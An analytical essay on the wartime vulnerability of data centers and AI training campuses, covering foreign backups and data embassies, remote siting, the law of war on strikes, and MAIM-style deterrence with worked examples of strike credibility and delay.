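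MiroHost's experience is good evidence for moving before an attack but offers little evidence about moving afterward, since most of the customers who escaped were already abroad. The preparation was also expensive. Olshansky told Stokel-Walker that the company had in effect doubled its computing capacity. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, said that cloud providers already let customers spread their work across regions, but many customers don't because of the cost and complexity.

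The government's own services did fairly well. In October the digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, said that many data centers in Kyiv had stopped working but that state digital services were still running, thanks to copies abroad and underground (UA.News' *Data centers in Kyiv have been damaged*). Melnyk's *Які ризики має перенесення держсервісів за кордон через атаки РФ на дата-центри* (October 2, 2026) reports that some state services stopped after the strikes. Both accounts can be right if the interruptions were short or affected agencies without a working backup.

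Ferchuk's deputy, Vitalii Balashov, said that companies with everything in one data center suffered most. In InternetUA's *Під землю, за кордон, у хмару* (2026), he gives the example of a city service or information board in one region that runs on a server in Kyiv, so a strike on the capital shuts it down. Most customers' data survived. The owners of one damaged data center decided not to rebuild it and will have to replace its capacity elsewhere.

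A copy of the data abroad does not by itself keep a service running. A power failure at De Novo, a Ukrainian cloud provider, took government platforms and major companies' services offline for hours, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Most online services restored in Ukraine after data center outage*. To avoid a similar outage, an agency needs servers already running at the second site, up-to-date data and a tested way to redirect its users.

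### Data embassies

If a government stores its records abroad, the host country's police and courts could search or seize the servers. Estonia addressed this risk in a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of important state data and systems in a data center. The agreement makes Estonia's rooms and equipment there inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials can't search or confiscate what is inside, and they need Estonia's consent to enter. This is why people call the site a "data embassy", although it isn't part of Estonia's diplomatic mission.

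Ukraine wants something similar. Its draft strategy describes two forms:

- A data center inside a Ukrainian embassy. The strategy calls embassy premises Ukraine's sovereign territory, which is a common mistake. They remain the host's territory, but the host's officials may not enter without permission.
- A data center elsewhere in a partner country, under a treaty that gives rented rooms and equipment equivalent protection.

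The second form has much more room for servers. Balashov said diplomatic status wouldn't automatically extend Ukrainian law to the site, so the treaty would have to settle which country's law applies to the data. Ukraine is in talks with Luxembourg and others but hasn't chosen a location, according to UA.News' *Україна планує створити дата-центр за кордоном для захисту державних даних*.

Estonia's data copies in Luxembourg get their physical protection from their location, not their legal status, because Russia would have to attack a NATO member to destroy them.

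Ukraine doesn't plan to send everything abroad. Secret data has to stay in the country, and Balashov said a copy of other state data must stay too. Tetiana Khabibrakhmanova, who heads an alliance that campaigns for Ukraine's digital sovereignty, supports having a reserve abroad but warns that the state could lose control of its critical data if it moved all of it there. Encryption can stop a host from reading the files, but the host can still disconnect the servers.

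### Laws that keep data at home

Other governments restrict storage abroad more tightly. Since September 2015, companies that collect Russians' personal data have generally had to keep their main database of it in Russia, though they can send copies abroad under certain conditions. Infobae reports that pro-Kremlin military bloggers blame the 2019 "sovereign internet" law for making foreign backups harder. That law mainly concerns state control of internet traffic, so the storage rule is probably the bigger obstacle.

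In the UAE, the central bank requires banks to keep their main records in the country, and a 2019 law generally bars companies from storing health data abroad. Governments make such rules partly to protect privacy and to give their own investigators access to the data. But a bank that follows the central bank's rule has to keep its main records within range of Iranian drones, even if it also has a backup in Europe.

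Ukraine's experience suggests that a government can suspend these laws quickly. The order of March 12 came 16 days after the invasion. But a company could lose its only data center on the first night, so an exception for encrypted backups would be more useful before a war than during one.

### Russian companies look abroad

After the Ukrainian strikes in October, Russian companies began looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and, to a lesser extent, Belarus. TechRadar reports that Yevgeny Svidersky, a vice president at the cloud company ITGlobal.com, said interest had risen sharply. His company could profit from that interest, but two other industry sources said that some companies had already started to move work. Nobody has published how much work they have moved.

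Alexey Borshchov, who designs AI projects for the Russian company Avandok, said companies were looking for a second location and didn't intend to move their main infrastructure. This seems realistic because the storage law still applies.

Belarus borders Ukraine, so its data centers are within easy reach of Ukrainian drones, and its alliance with Russia might make Ukraine more willing to strike them. Much of Kazakhstan is farther away, and a strike there would hit a country that isn't in the war. Russian officials have also considered building AI data centers in both countries, but sanctions would make the centers hard to equip.

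### What an AI developer could take along

The files an AI developer needs are small compared with what Ukraine moved. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Adding the checkpoint and training text from the earlier examples brings the total to 216 terabytes, which would fit on the three Snowballs Amazon first sent to Ukraine. A 10-gigabit link could send all of this abroad in two days. Video and older versions of the model could take far more space, but the developer could leave most of those behind.

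Moving the hardware is much harder. Foxconn's design for a gigawatt site has 3,557 racks. If a truck carried ten, moving them would take more than 350 trips, and workers would also have to disconnect the liquid cooling and reassemble everything. Yandex's much smaller move suggests this is possible in principle, but the chips would then need another site with a gigawatt of power and cooling, which could take years to build.

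Copying the weights abroad also creates another place where a spy could steal them. A developer can encrypt a backup and keep the key at home, as Ukraine can with its embassy copies. But the foreign site has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the developer must trust the people and equipment there.

### Renting compute abroad

A developer that has lost its chips could try to rent others, but it would face several obstacles:

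- **Spare capacity.** Going by Epoch AI's estimates, replacing the compute at Colossus 2 would take more than a fifth of all AI compute outside the United States and China, and other customers are already using most of that. An American developer would do better to look at home, where there is far more.
- **Export rules.** The United States could stop companies that use American chips from renting to a particular developer. The developer's own government might also restrict the export of model weights. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have done this for some of the most advanced models, but dropped it in May before companies had to comply.
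- **The host's consent.** A neutral country may not want to run a warring state's AI, especially if the military uses it, because its own data centers could become targets. In a crisis it might also claim capacity for itself, as Russia did with its 10% reserve.

A contract signed in peacetime reduces the first problem but can't remove the other two.

### Keeping the service or keeping the ability to train

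Keeping a finished model available takes far less hardware than training its successor. The 2 terabytes of weights in the example above would fit in the memory of a single modern rack, which could serve a government's most important offices from abroad. Serving millions of customers would take many more racks, but the developer could add them gradually, limit each person's use, or switch some users to a smaller model. The racks could also be spread across more than one country.

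Training is much less flexible. Suppose a run needs 90 days on a whole campus, and the developer can rent only a tenth of that capacity abroad. At the same efficiency, the run would take 900 days, or about two and a half years. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about ten times as large by then. The developer could use the rented chips to improve its existing model or train a smaller one, but it would probably fall behind its competitors.

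MiroHost avoided this kind of loss by doubling its capacity in advance. To do the same, a developer with one gigawatt campus would have to build a second, which would cost about $44 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. The developer could use both campuses in peacetime and would keep half its compute if an enemy destroyed one. A developer that already plans to build several campuses could get much of this protection by putting one of them in another country, provided that country is less exposed to the same enemy.

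## Should AI data centers be built far from cities?

Campuses that only train models should probably be built far from cities. A few kilometers of open land would protect neighbors from explosions and falling debris at a fairly low cost. But distance doesn't help people who rely on a data center's services, and it removes one legal obstacle to attacking the site.

### The proposal

The best-known proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper that introduced MAIM. In a short paragraph, the paper recommends building data centers in remote locations as one way to keep MAIM stable, so that an attack on an AI project doesn't grow into a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the nuclear superpowers deliberately kept their missile silos and command posts "far from major population centers," a principle they call "city avoidance." By analogy, they argue that large AI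 data centers should be in remote areas too, so that attacking one "would not put cities into the crossfire."

The paragraph has only three sentences. It doesn't define "remote" or "large", and it doesn't estimate the cost.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes remote data centers to make the people who would otherwise live nearby safer, but it doesn't claim that remoteness would protect the data centers themselves. Elsewhere, the paper criticizes the idea of a government superintelligence project in an American desert, because rivals could easily see the site by satellite and attack it. It also calls for states to agree not to fortify their data centers, since MAIM depends on each side being able to disable the other's projects.

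### Sparing cities in the Cold War

In a June 1962 speech at the University of Michigan, US defense secretary Robert McNamara said the main aim in a nuclear war should be "the destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population." The United States would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities, which would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American ones.

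The doctrine didn't last. Soviet officials rejected it, and critics pointed out that a plan to destroy Soviet missiles looked like preparation for a first strike. By 1965 McNamara was measuring deterrence by the ability to kill a quarter to a third of the Soviet population.

McNamara's speech was about which targets to attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues write about where to build data centers. The choices are linked because an attacker can't spare cities if its targets are inside them.

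The claim that superpowers intentionally kept missile silos and command facilities away from cities is only partly true. The United States put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, mostly on the thinly populated Great Plains, but the Air Force had other reasons to choose those places, including cheap land, existing bases, the missiles' range and distance from Soviet submarines. It put its 54 larger Titan II missiles around Tucson, Wichita and Little Rock. The headquarters of the American bomber and missile force was just outside Omaha, and the Pentagon is across the river from Washington.

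The analogy holds insofar as silos and data centers are both fixed targets that an enemy can find, and an attack on either kills fewer people if fewer people live nearby.

Distance from cities should protect civilians better for data centers than it did for missile silos. In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a Soviet attack on American silos would kill between 2 million and 20 million people, mostly because wind would carry fallout to distant towns. A conventional strike on a data center causes no fallout unless there is a reactor next door.

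The analogy fails when civilians use the data center. Nobody's bank or hospital runs on a missile silo.

### When a data center becomes a military objective

The law of war allows attacks only on military objectives. An object is a military objective if it meets two conditions:

1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

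"Purpose" here means intended future use. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains that "dual-use" is not a legal category. An object that serves both soldiers and civilians is a military objective if it meets the two conditions and a civilian object otherwise.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test in detail. A data center that processes military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI would meet the first condition. An army must be using that particular building now, or planning to. A contract with the building's owner isn't enough, and neither is the fact that a model the army uses was once trained there.

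A training campus would therefore probably be a military objective while it trained a model for an army, but not after it went back to commercial work, even if the army kept using the finished model elsewhere.

A strike is harder to justify legally in the case MAIM is meant for, where a rival fears that a commercial model might one day bring its owner dominance, because the military use is only a possibility. Just Security quotes the American military's legal manual, under which a hypothetical or speculative advantage doesn't justify an attack. A strike in peacetime would also have to satisfy the separate rules on when a state may use force at all.

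### The claims about the Gulf and Kyiv

Lawfare reports that Iran claimed the American military used the AWS sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Iranian state television suggested that the attacks were meant to find out what role the sites played. Just Security notes that this aim can't justify an attack, because the attacker has to establish that a target is a military objective before striking it. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the target as civilian.

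*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did military work. Cloud companies don't publish customer lists or say where each customer's work runs, and they can move that work between sites.

*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) calls the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but that public information isn't enough for a definitive judgment. Just Security's view seems better supported, though Iran has published nothing that would prove its claim that the sites had a military use.

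The Russian Defense Ministry said that the Datagroup site it struck in Kyiv on September 25 processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian military, according to the Russian state media report *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (Sputnik, 2026). If that was true, the site probably met both conditions. But the ministry hasn't published evidence, and Ukraine calls its data centers civilian.

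UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* quotes Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, who thinks the strikes probably broke the law of war. Kubo Mačák, a legal scholar, said that storing military intelligence could make a data center a lawful target, but hosting propaganda accounts would not.

### Which harm counts?

Even when a data center is a military objective, the rule of proportionality prohibits attacking it if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

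Lawyers disagree about how the laws of war apply to data centers that hold both military and civilian servers. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel treat an indivisible object as a military objective in its entirety, so an attacker doesn't have to count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must count it. Moffet and Travers go further and argue that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate, because an explosion can't be confined to the military servers.

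The effect of distance depends on the kind of harm:

| Harm | Does it count? | Does distance from a city reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and damage nearby | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths among civilian staff | Yes, in principle | No |
| Damage to civilian servers in a shared building | Yes for the ICRC, no for the United States and Israel | No |
| Deaths because a medical service fails | Yes, if the attacker could foresee them | No |
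| Lost access to a bank account | Generally not, unless it leads to physical harm | No |

Lawyers haven't settled whether the loss of a system's functions can count as harm when nobody is hurt and nothing is physically damaged.

A strike on a military data center is easier to justify legally if the site is remote than if it is in a city. Both sides of the dispute agree that an attacker must count harm to people living nearby. If nobody lives nearby, an attacker that follows the American view has little to weigh except harm to the staff and any foreseeable deaths from lost services. The easier legal case may also make a threat to strike the site more believable.

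Backup sites make a strike harder to justify. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, argues that backups don't affect whether attacking a data center offers a definite military advantage. But as Just Security points out, backups reduce the size of that advantage, and therefore how much civilian harm an attacker may lawfully cause. Datagroup's backup sites worked, so Russia apparently gained little.

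### Two kinds of victims

The Datagroup site was in a Kyiv business center, 300 meters from a metro entrance, according to Mediasat's *Russian drone hits Kyiv data center building home to internet provider Datagroup* (2026). The strike killed four people, the BBC reported, but customers kept their service. Ukraine's strike on the Yandex site at Sasovo, a town of about 25,000 people, hurt nobody but shut down the whole data center, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*.

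These two strikes are too few to measure how much distance helps, since luck and the time of day also matter. But distance can be expected to help because fewer people live where stray drones and debris would fall. Suppose they fall within an area of 10 square kilometers. An area that size holds about 35,000 people in Kyiv, which has about 3,500 people per square kilometer, but only 50 in farmland with five people per square kilometer.

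Staff are at risk wherever the site is. A campus may need only a few hundred workers once it is finished, but it can have thousands during construction. Shelters and early warnings would protect workers better than a different location would. MiroHost's employees were in a shelter elsewhere when Russia destroyed the company's data center, Stokel-Walker reports.

When a data center fails, the loss of its services can hurt people hundreds of kilometers away. The Yandex outages affected airport websites and glucose monitors, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a research group on digital economic security. A failed glucose monitor can endanger a diabetic however far away the data center is. DIESL's data also suggest that organizations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova use Yandex's email and other internet services.

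Running copies of a service at other sites reduces the harm to users if one site is attacked. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centers out geographically, which is different from putting them in remote places. An attack on one giant campus in a desert would endanger almost no neighbors but could leave millions of users without service. Replacing that campus with ten small sites in ten cities would limit the loss of service but expose more neighbors.

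Remote siting therefore suits training campuses best, because they have few users who would notice an outage.

### The duty in Article 58

The law also puts duties on the defender. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, which CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* quotes, requires the parties to a conflict to do three things "to the maximum extent feasible":

- try to move civilians and civilian objects under their control away from military objectives;
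- "avoid locating military objectives within or near densely populated areas";
- take other necessary precautions to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations.

According to Just Security, the general duty to take feasible precautions is part of customary law, so it also binds states that are not party to the protocol, such as the United States and Iran.

If the Ukrainian military did use the Datagroup site, Ukraine would also have to explain, under Article 58, why it couldn't do that work somewhere less crowded. It might have a good reason, since a country at war has to use the buildings and cables it already has. Even if Ukraine had no good reason, Russia would still have to obey the rules on proportionality and precautions.

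A government can't move a data center once a war has started, so the duty has most effect if governments consider it beforehand. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime decisions about location may determine the risk to civilians in a war. An ICRC blog post, *Before the fighting begins* (2026), likewise recommends considering civilian protection when planning military objectives.

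Article 58 doesn't require a company to build an ordinary commercial data center in the countryside, because the data center isn't a military objective. The problem arises when an army starts using a data center already in a city. Moffet and Travers want states to physically separate military data centers from civilian ones. They compare an army's data center to a munitions factory, which a state shouldn't put in a residential area.

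UNIDIR leaves open whether the law requires such strict separation. Separation would be difficult in practice because military and civilian systems share cables and software, as McKenzie and Massingham point out in *Taking care*. Armies also want the advanced chips that commercial clouds have. Just Security suggests less drastic measures. An army could use separate modules that hold no civilian data, or at least avoid data centers that run health or banking services.

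Governments could apply this rule to AI campuses without moving any of them. An army that needs a commercial model could run it at a site outside cities and leave the developer's urban data centers to civilian customers.

### What a remote site costs

Most of the extra costs are small compared with the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt campus. The following figures are rough:

- Land: American farmland costs a little over $4,000 an acre on average, so a site the size of Stargate Abilene's 875 acres would cost about $4 million. Data center land in Northern Virginia has sold for more than $2 million an acre, or at least $1.75 billion for the same area.
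- Power: At $3 million a kilometer, a new 100 km transmission line would cost $300 million, less than 1% of the total. The bigger problem is the wait for a new line, much of which a remote site near an existing power plant or gas pipeline could avoid.
- Water: Evaporative cooling for a gigawatt campus uses about as much water as 120,000 Americans use at home. A small rural county may not have that much to spare. Dry coolers would avoid the problem.
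- Fiber: At $60,000 a kilometer, two separate 200 km routes, in case one is cut, would cost $24 million.
- Delay: Light in a fiber covers 200 km in a thousandth of a second. A site 1,000 km from its users adds about ten thousandths of a second to each exchange, which doesn't matter for training and hardly matters for a chatbot.
- Labor: A site far from any town needs temporary housing for thousands of builders, and it has to pay electricians enough to make them come. Once the campus opens, it needs far fewer people.

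Land and delay give a developer little reason to stay in a city. Power matters more, and it can favor either choice.

The cost of winning local consent is harder to estimate. A remote site has fewer neighbors to object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills, but the project is a much bigger change for the people who do live there. The possibility of an attack could add to their objections. Around 1980, the US Air Force planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Ranchers and the Mormon Church opposed the plan, and President Reagan dropped it in 1981. A data center is much less alarming than a nuclear missile, but residents might still ask why their county should take a risk that the government wants to keep away from cities.

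### How remote are the largest sites?

Stokel-Walker writes that data centers are often in remote areas, and Moffet and Travers think most stand in less populated industrial zones. Neither gives a count of AI sites, and an industrial zone at the edge of a city isn't very remote.

Most of the largest American AI campuses are near cities. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people. Stargate Abilene is on the outskirts of a city of about 130,000, and New Carlisle is about 20 km from South Bend, a city of about 100,000. As a rough test, a site is remote if it is more than 30 km from any city of at least 50,000 people. Of the five largest campuses planned for 2028, only Meta's Hyperion, in rural Louisiana, seems to meet this test.

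This test may be too strict. A campus 10 km outside a small city already has far fewer neighbors than a business center in Kyiv, and its builders can live in town.

### Defense and repair

Mehdi Paryavi, who founded a data center think tank and advises the UN, argues that remoteness no longer protects data centers. TechCentral.ie's *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets* reports that he suggests bunkers or missile defenses, and wants Europe to concentrate its data centers in a few heavily secured zones. His objection doesn't refute Hendrycks and colleagues, who favor remote sites to protect the people who would otherwise live nearby. His zones would be easier to defend, but an attack that got through could destroy more.

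A data center's survival depends more on its distance from the enemy than on its distance from cities. A campus far from cities can still be within an enemy's reach, as Sasovo was. A former head of Yandex in Ukraine estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centers are in and around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones, according to tv3.lt's *Ukrainos dronai privertė Rusiją ieškoti slėptuvių*. In October the governor of Kemerovo, a Siberian region more than 3,000 km from Ukraine, proposed putting data centers in disused open-pit mines, which would combine distance with some natural shelter.

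Data centers far from cities are harder to equip with air defenses, but those defenses are easier to use. Air defenses around a city also cover the data centers inside it, while a remote campus needs its own radars, launchers and crews, which are scarce. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect new data center hubs to change defense planning. Once defenses are in place, gunners at a remote site can fire with less fear of hitting houses, and a drone over empty farmland is easier to recognize as a threat than one over a busy city.

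Fires may be more dangerous at a remote site. Many rural fire departments in the United States rely on volunteers and have little equipment, so a gigawatt campus would probably need its own fire brigade. The site would also need roads or railways strong enough to carry large replacement transformers, though the longer trip would add only a few days to the years it can take to get one.

Blast and debris mostly endanger people nearby, so building a data center a few kilometers outside a city gives civilians most of the protection that distance can offer. Moving it another hundred kilometers out may add years of waiting for a power line and save few additional lives, unless it also puts the campus out of the enemy's range.

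## Does exposure make a threat to strike believable?

A threat to strike data centers is more believable when they are exposed, but if their owner has nuclear weapons, the fear of retaliation probably matters more. A strike on remote sites would kill fewer people. That would strengthen deterrence, but it would also make a strike, including a mistaken one, easier to order in a crisis.

### How MAIM relies on exposed sites

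MAIM works only if rivals can find and disable each other's AI projects. A large, visible data center helps make that possible. But Hendrycks and colleagues rank physical attack behind espionage, covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and say it is probably unnecessary. Bombing therefore matters mainly as a last resort, if a developer's security is good enough to keep out spies and hackers.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect data centers to stay exposed because the buildings are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. They also stress that MAIM is a threat of preemption, in which a state threatens to disable a project it sees as an imminent danger. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to fire back after an attack.

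### When is a threat believable?

A threat is believable if the state making it would expect to gain more than it loses by carrying it out:

*p* × *G* > *q* × *R* + *D* + *S*

- *p* is the chance that the strike stops the project for long enough to matter.
- *G* is what stopping the project is worth to the attacker.
- *q* is the chance that the victim retaliates.
- *R* is the cost of that retaliation, including any wider war.
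- *D* is the weight the attacker gives to the civilian deaths it expects to cause.
- *S* is the cost of losing support among allies, neutral countries and its own public.

Remote siting mainly lowers *D* and *S*. It may also lower *q*, since a government that has lost a building is under less pressure to hit back than one that has lost thousands of citizens. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, lists remote siting among the policies for people who want MAIM to work, because it would reduce loss of life and the risk of escalation. But the victim would still have been attacked on its own territory and lost property worth tens of billions of dollars, so *q* might not fall much.

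Remoteness doesn't change *R*, because the victim has the same weapons wherever it builds its data centers. It doesn't change *G* either, because *G* depends on what the attacker fears. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other even with advanced AI, so a state with a huge lead in AI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If leaders share his view, stopping a rival's project is worth much less to them than MAIM assumes. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly fears losing its nuclear deterrent might still attack.

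This example uses invented numbers to show when siting matters. If stopping the project is worth 100 units and the strike has a 30% chance of success, the expected gain is 30 units. *D* and *S* together subtract 15 units near a city and 5 at a remote site, and retaliation subtracts 1,000.

| Chance of retaliation | Expected cost near a city | Expected cost at a remote site | Where is the threat believable? |
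|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 15 | At both sites |
| 2% | 35 | 25 | Only at the remote site |
| 20% | 215 | 205 | At neither site |

A data center's location determines whether a strike is worthwhile only when the attacker's expected gains and losses are already close. Reducing the chance of retaliation by one percentage point would help the attacker as much as the entire reduction in deaths and lost support that comes from the location.

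For an attack on the American mainland, the last row seems the most realistic. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they think a missile strike on a data center would probably be even more dangerous for the attacker. Mueller adds that a large physical strike would be obvious, while cyberattacks and sabotage might remain covert. A threat of sabotage is therefore easier to believe than a threat of bombing. Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to fire missiles at American data centers than to hack them, partly because Washington might mistake the missiles for nuclear ones.

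### Deterrence before a crisis, temptation during one

People who favor exposed, remote sites can argue that a believable threat makes a strike unnecessary. A government that expects to lose its main campus has less reason to rush for dominance, for example by letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a determined government would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its project.

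The opposite argument is that lower expected harm also makes a mistaken strike more likely. In a crisis, leaders have little time and poor information. An adviser who can promise few civilian deaths will find it easier to persuade them to strike, even if the rival isn't trying to seize dominance.

Both effects are plausible, and their sizes are unknown. In the following example, remote siting always doubles the chance of a strike in a given situation, but the threat deters a dash more effectively in some cases than in others.

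| | Near a city | Remote, moderate deterrence | Remote, strong deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dash for dominance | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a strike if there is a dash | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of a mistaken strike if there is no dash | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Total chance of a strike | 15% | 20% | 12.5% |

With moderate deterrence, the threat prevents half of the dashes, but the total chance of a strike still rises from 15% to 20% because mistakes become more common. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer people nearby, but if any strike could start a nuclear war, even a small increase in the chance of a strike could cause more deaths than remoteness prevents.

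The argument therefore depends heavily on how well states can see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a state with poor information might miss a rival's advance or sabotage normal work by mistake. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their warning that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

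Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) would create these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections, talks and gradual escalation. They are right that faulty intelligence reports would be dangerous without MAIM too. But governments can choose how exposed their data centers are, so the reply doesn't show that governments should leave them easy to destroy.

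Exposed data centers are less destabilizing than exposed nuclear missiles in one respect. A state that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them first, because it needs them to retaliate. Losing a data center would leave the state's missiles intact, and a commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's post points out that the state could also still sabotage the attacker's AI project.

The pressure to act quickly comes from the project's schedule instead. Mazarr argues that a state with superintelligence could prevent a strike, so its rival has to act early, when its evidence is weakest. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, warns in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the project's last stage could be too fast for a rival to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that stage to take months to years. If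 they are right, leaders would have time to try milder measures before bombing.

### Stay exposed or add protection?

Mazarr thinks the threat behind MAIM isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without nuclear weapons. This objection is strong if the aim is to cripple a whole national industry, since by the estimates given earlier, destroying the five largest American sites would remove only about 18% of the country's AI compute. It is weaker if the aim is to stop a single training run on one campus, although China would still have trouble reaching a campus far inland.

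Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also object that stopping a project voluntarily hurts a state about as much as losing it to an attack, so the threat gives the state little reason to stop. This seems right for a cyberattack that only ruins a model. But a bomb also destroys hardware, while a government that halts a training run keeps its data center and can use it for other work. Physical exposure therefore adds a penalty for refusing to stop, though that penalty may be small compared with what a government thinks it could gain by continuing.

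Mazarr proposes almost the opposite of mutual exposure. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would also disperse, conceal and harden its own AI infrastructure. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. MAIM, by contrast, depends on each side being able to strike first successfully. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

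Hendrycks and Khoja object that protecting AI projects would take a lot of time and effort, making the projects less competitive, and that a secretive, heavily fortified race would cause panic. The transition to underground data centers could be especially dangerous, because they take years to build and a rival could attack before they are finished.

This argument works well against bunkers but less well against dispersal. Developers already use several sites for commercial reasons, and a rival would find it hard to treat another ordinary data center as preparation for war. Dispersal lowers *p* without hiding anything, although it also spreads the risk to more places.

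A government can also leave its data centers exposed and threaten severe retaliation for any attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as an alternative to accepting MAIM. The threat would make an attack less attractive by raising *q* × *R*, even if every building remained easy to hit. But if an attack came anyway, the government would have to choose between carrying out its threat and losing credibility.

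### How much time would a strike buy?

A strike may only slow a project down. If a 12-month training run loses 20% of its compute on the first day and carries on with the rest, it takes

12 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 15 months,

a delay of three months. More generally, if an attacker destroys a share *f* of the compute when a run of *N* months is already *t* months old, the delay is

(*N* − *t*) × *f* ÷ (1 − *f*).

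If the developer replaces the lost compute after *r* months, while the run is still going, the delay is only *f* × *r*.

| Share destroyed | Time of strike | Lost compute replaced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | First day | Not during the run | 3 months |
| 20% | After 6 months | Not during the run | 1.5 months |
| 20% | First day | After 3 months | About 18 days |
| 50% | First day | After 12 months | 6 months |
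| 100% | First day | After 24 months | 24 months |

These figures are based on the assumption that the run slows in proportion to the chips lost, and they exclude restart time. The delay would be longer if the strike also cut power to undamaged halls.

Spare capacity can keep the loss of chips from delaying a training run at all. A developer might use half its chips for the run and the other half for customers and experiments. If a strike destroyed a fifth of the chips in the run, the developer could replace them with a fifth of the others and finish on time. Its customers would get slower service, and some research would have to wait.

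Copies of the weights matter most when an attack destroys a whole campus. If that happens six months into a training run and replacing the campus takes two years, a developer with a recent copy stored elsewhere finishes about 24 months late. A developer without one must also repeat the first six months and finishes 30 months late. Copying the files costs little, so an attacker should expect the developer to have a recent copy.

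That leaves hardware as the main source of delay. Losing the same percentage of chips could delay a Chinese project longer than an American one, because China would find it harder to replace them.

Whether a three-month delay is worth a war depends on what the attacker does with the time. Delaney counts China as carrying out MAIM if it delays American AI development by at least six months. To delay a 12-month run by six months, an attacker would have to destroy a third of its compute on the first day, or half of it after six months, assuming the developer found no replacement. Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would cause a delay of at least six months if it expected American superintelligence to leave it powerless. His estimate also covers cyberattacks and sabotage, so it is not the chance of a missile strike.

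The attacker could also lose compute to retaliation. If each side destroyed 20% of the other's compute, both would slow by the same proportion and the leader would stay ahead. A state that is behind gains from an exchange of strikes only if it does more lasting damage than it suffers.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay an AI project. He cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A 12-month training run that lost 11% of its compute would take about a month and a half longer. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued more slowly. He says the sample is limited, and players in a game don't lose real data centers. Still, the calculation supports his view unless the attacker can destroy most of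 the compute a project could use.

### Would the attacker know that it worked?

An attacker also has to find out whether its strike succeeded. Oil refineries are a useful comparison because, like data centers, they give off a lot of heat when running. Meduza's *What really happens after Ukraine strikes a Russian oil refinery?* studied two refineries that Ukraine hit in 2026, using thermal satellite images detailed enough to distinguish individual processing units. It compared how much warmer each unit was than its surroundings before and after the strikes, which removed most of the effect of weather and time of day.

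At the refinery in Kstovo, the images confirmed that a drone strike on May 20 had stopped a main crude oil unit. The unit was still not working in late July, but the plant's total fuel output hadn't fallen much because it had four others. Reuters' sources said that a later strike had shut down a neighboring unit, but that unit was at its normal working temperature on July 18. Meduza's conclusion that it never stopped is too strong, because it could have stopped and restarted after the previous image, taken on May 23.

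The images also showed that another important unit at Kstovo had gone cold, although nobody had reported damage to it. Meduza couldn't tell whether a drone had hit it or it had run out of material to process.

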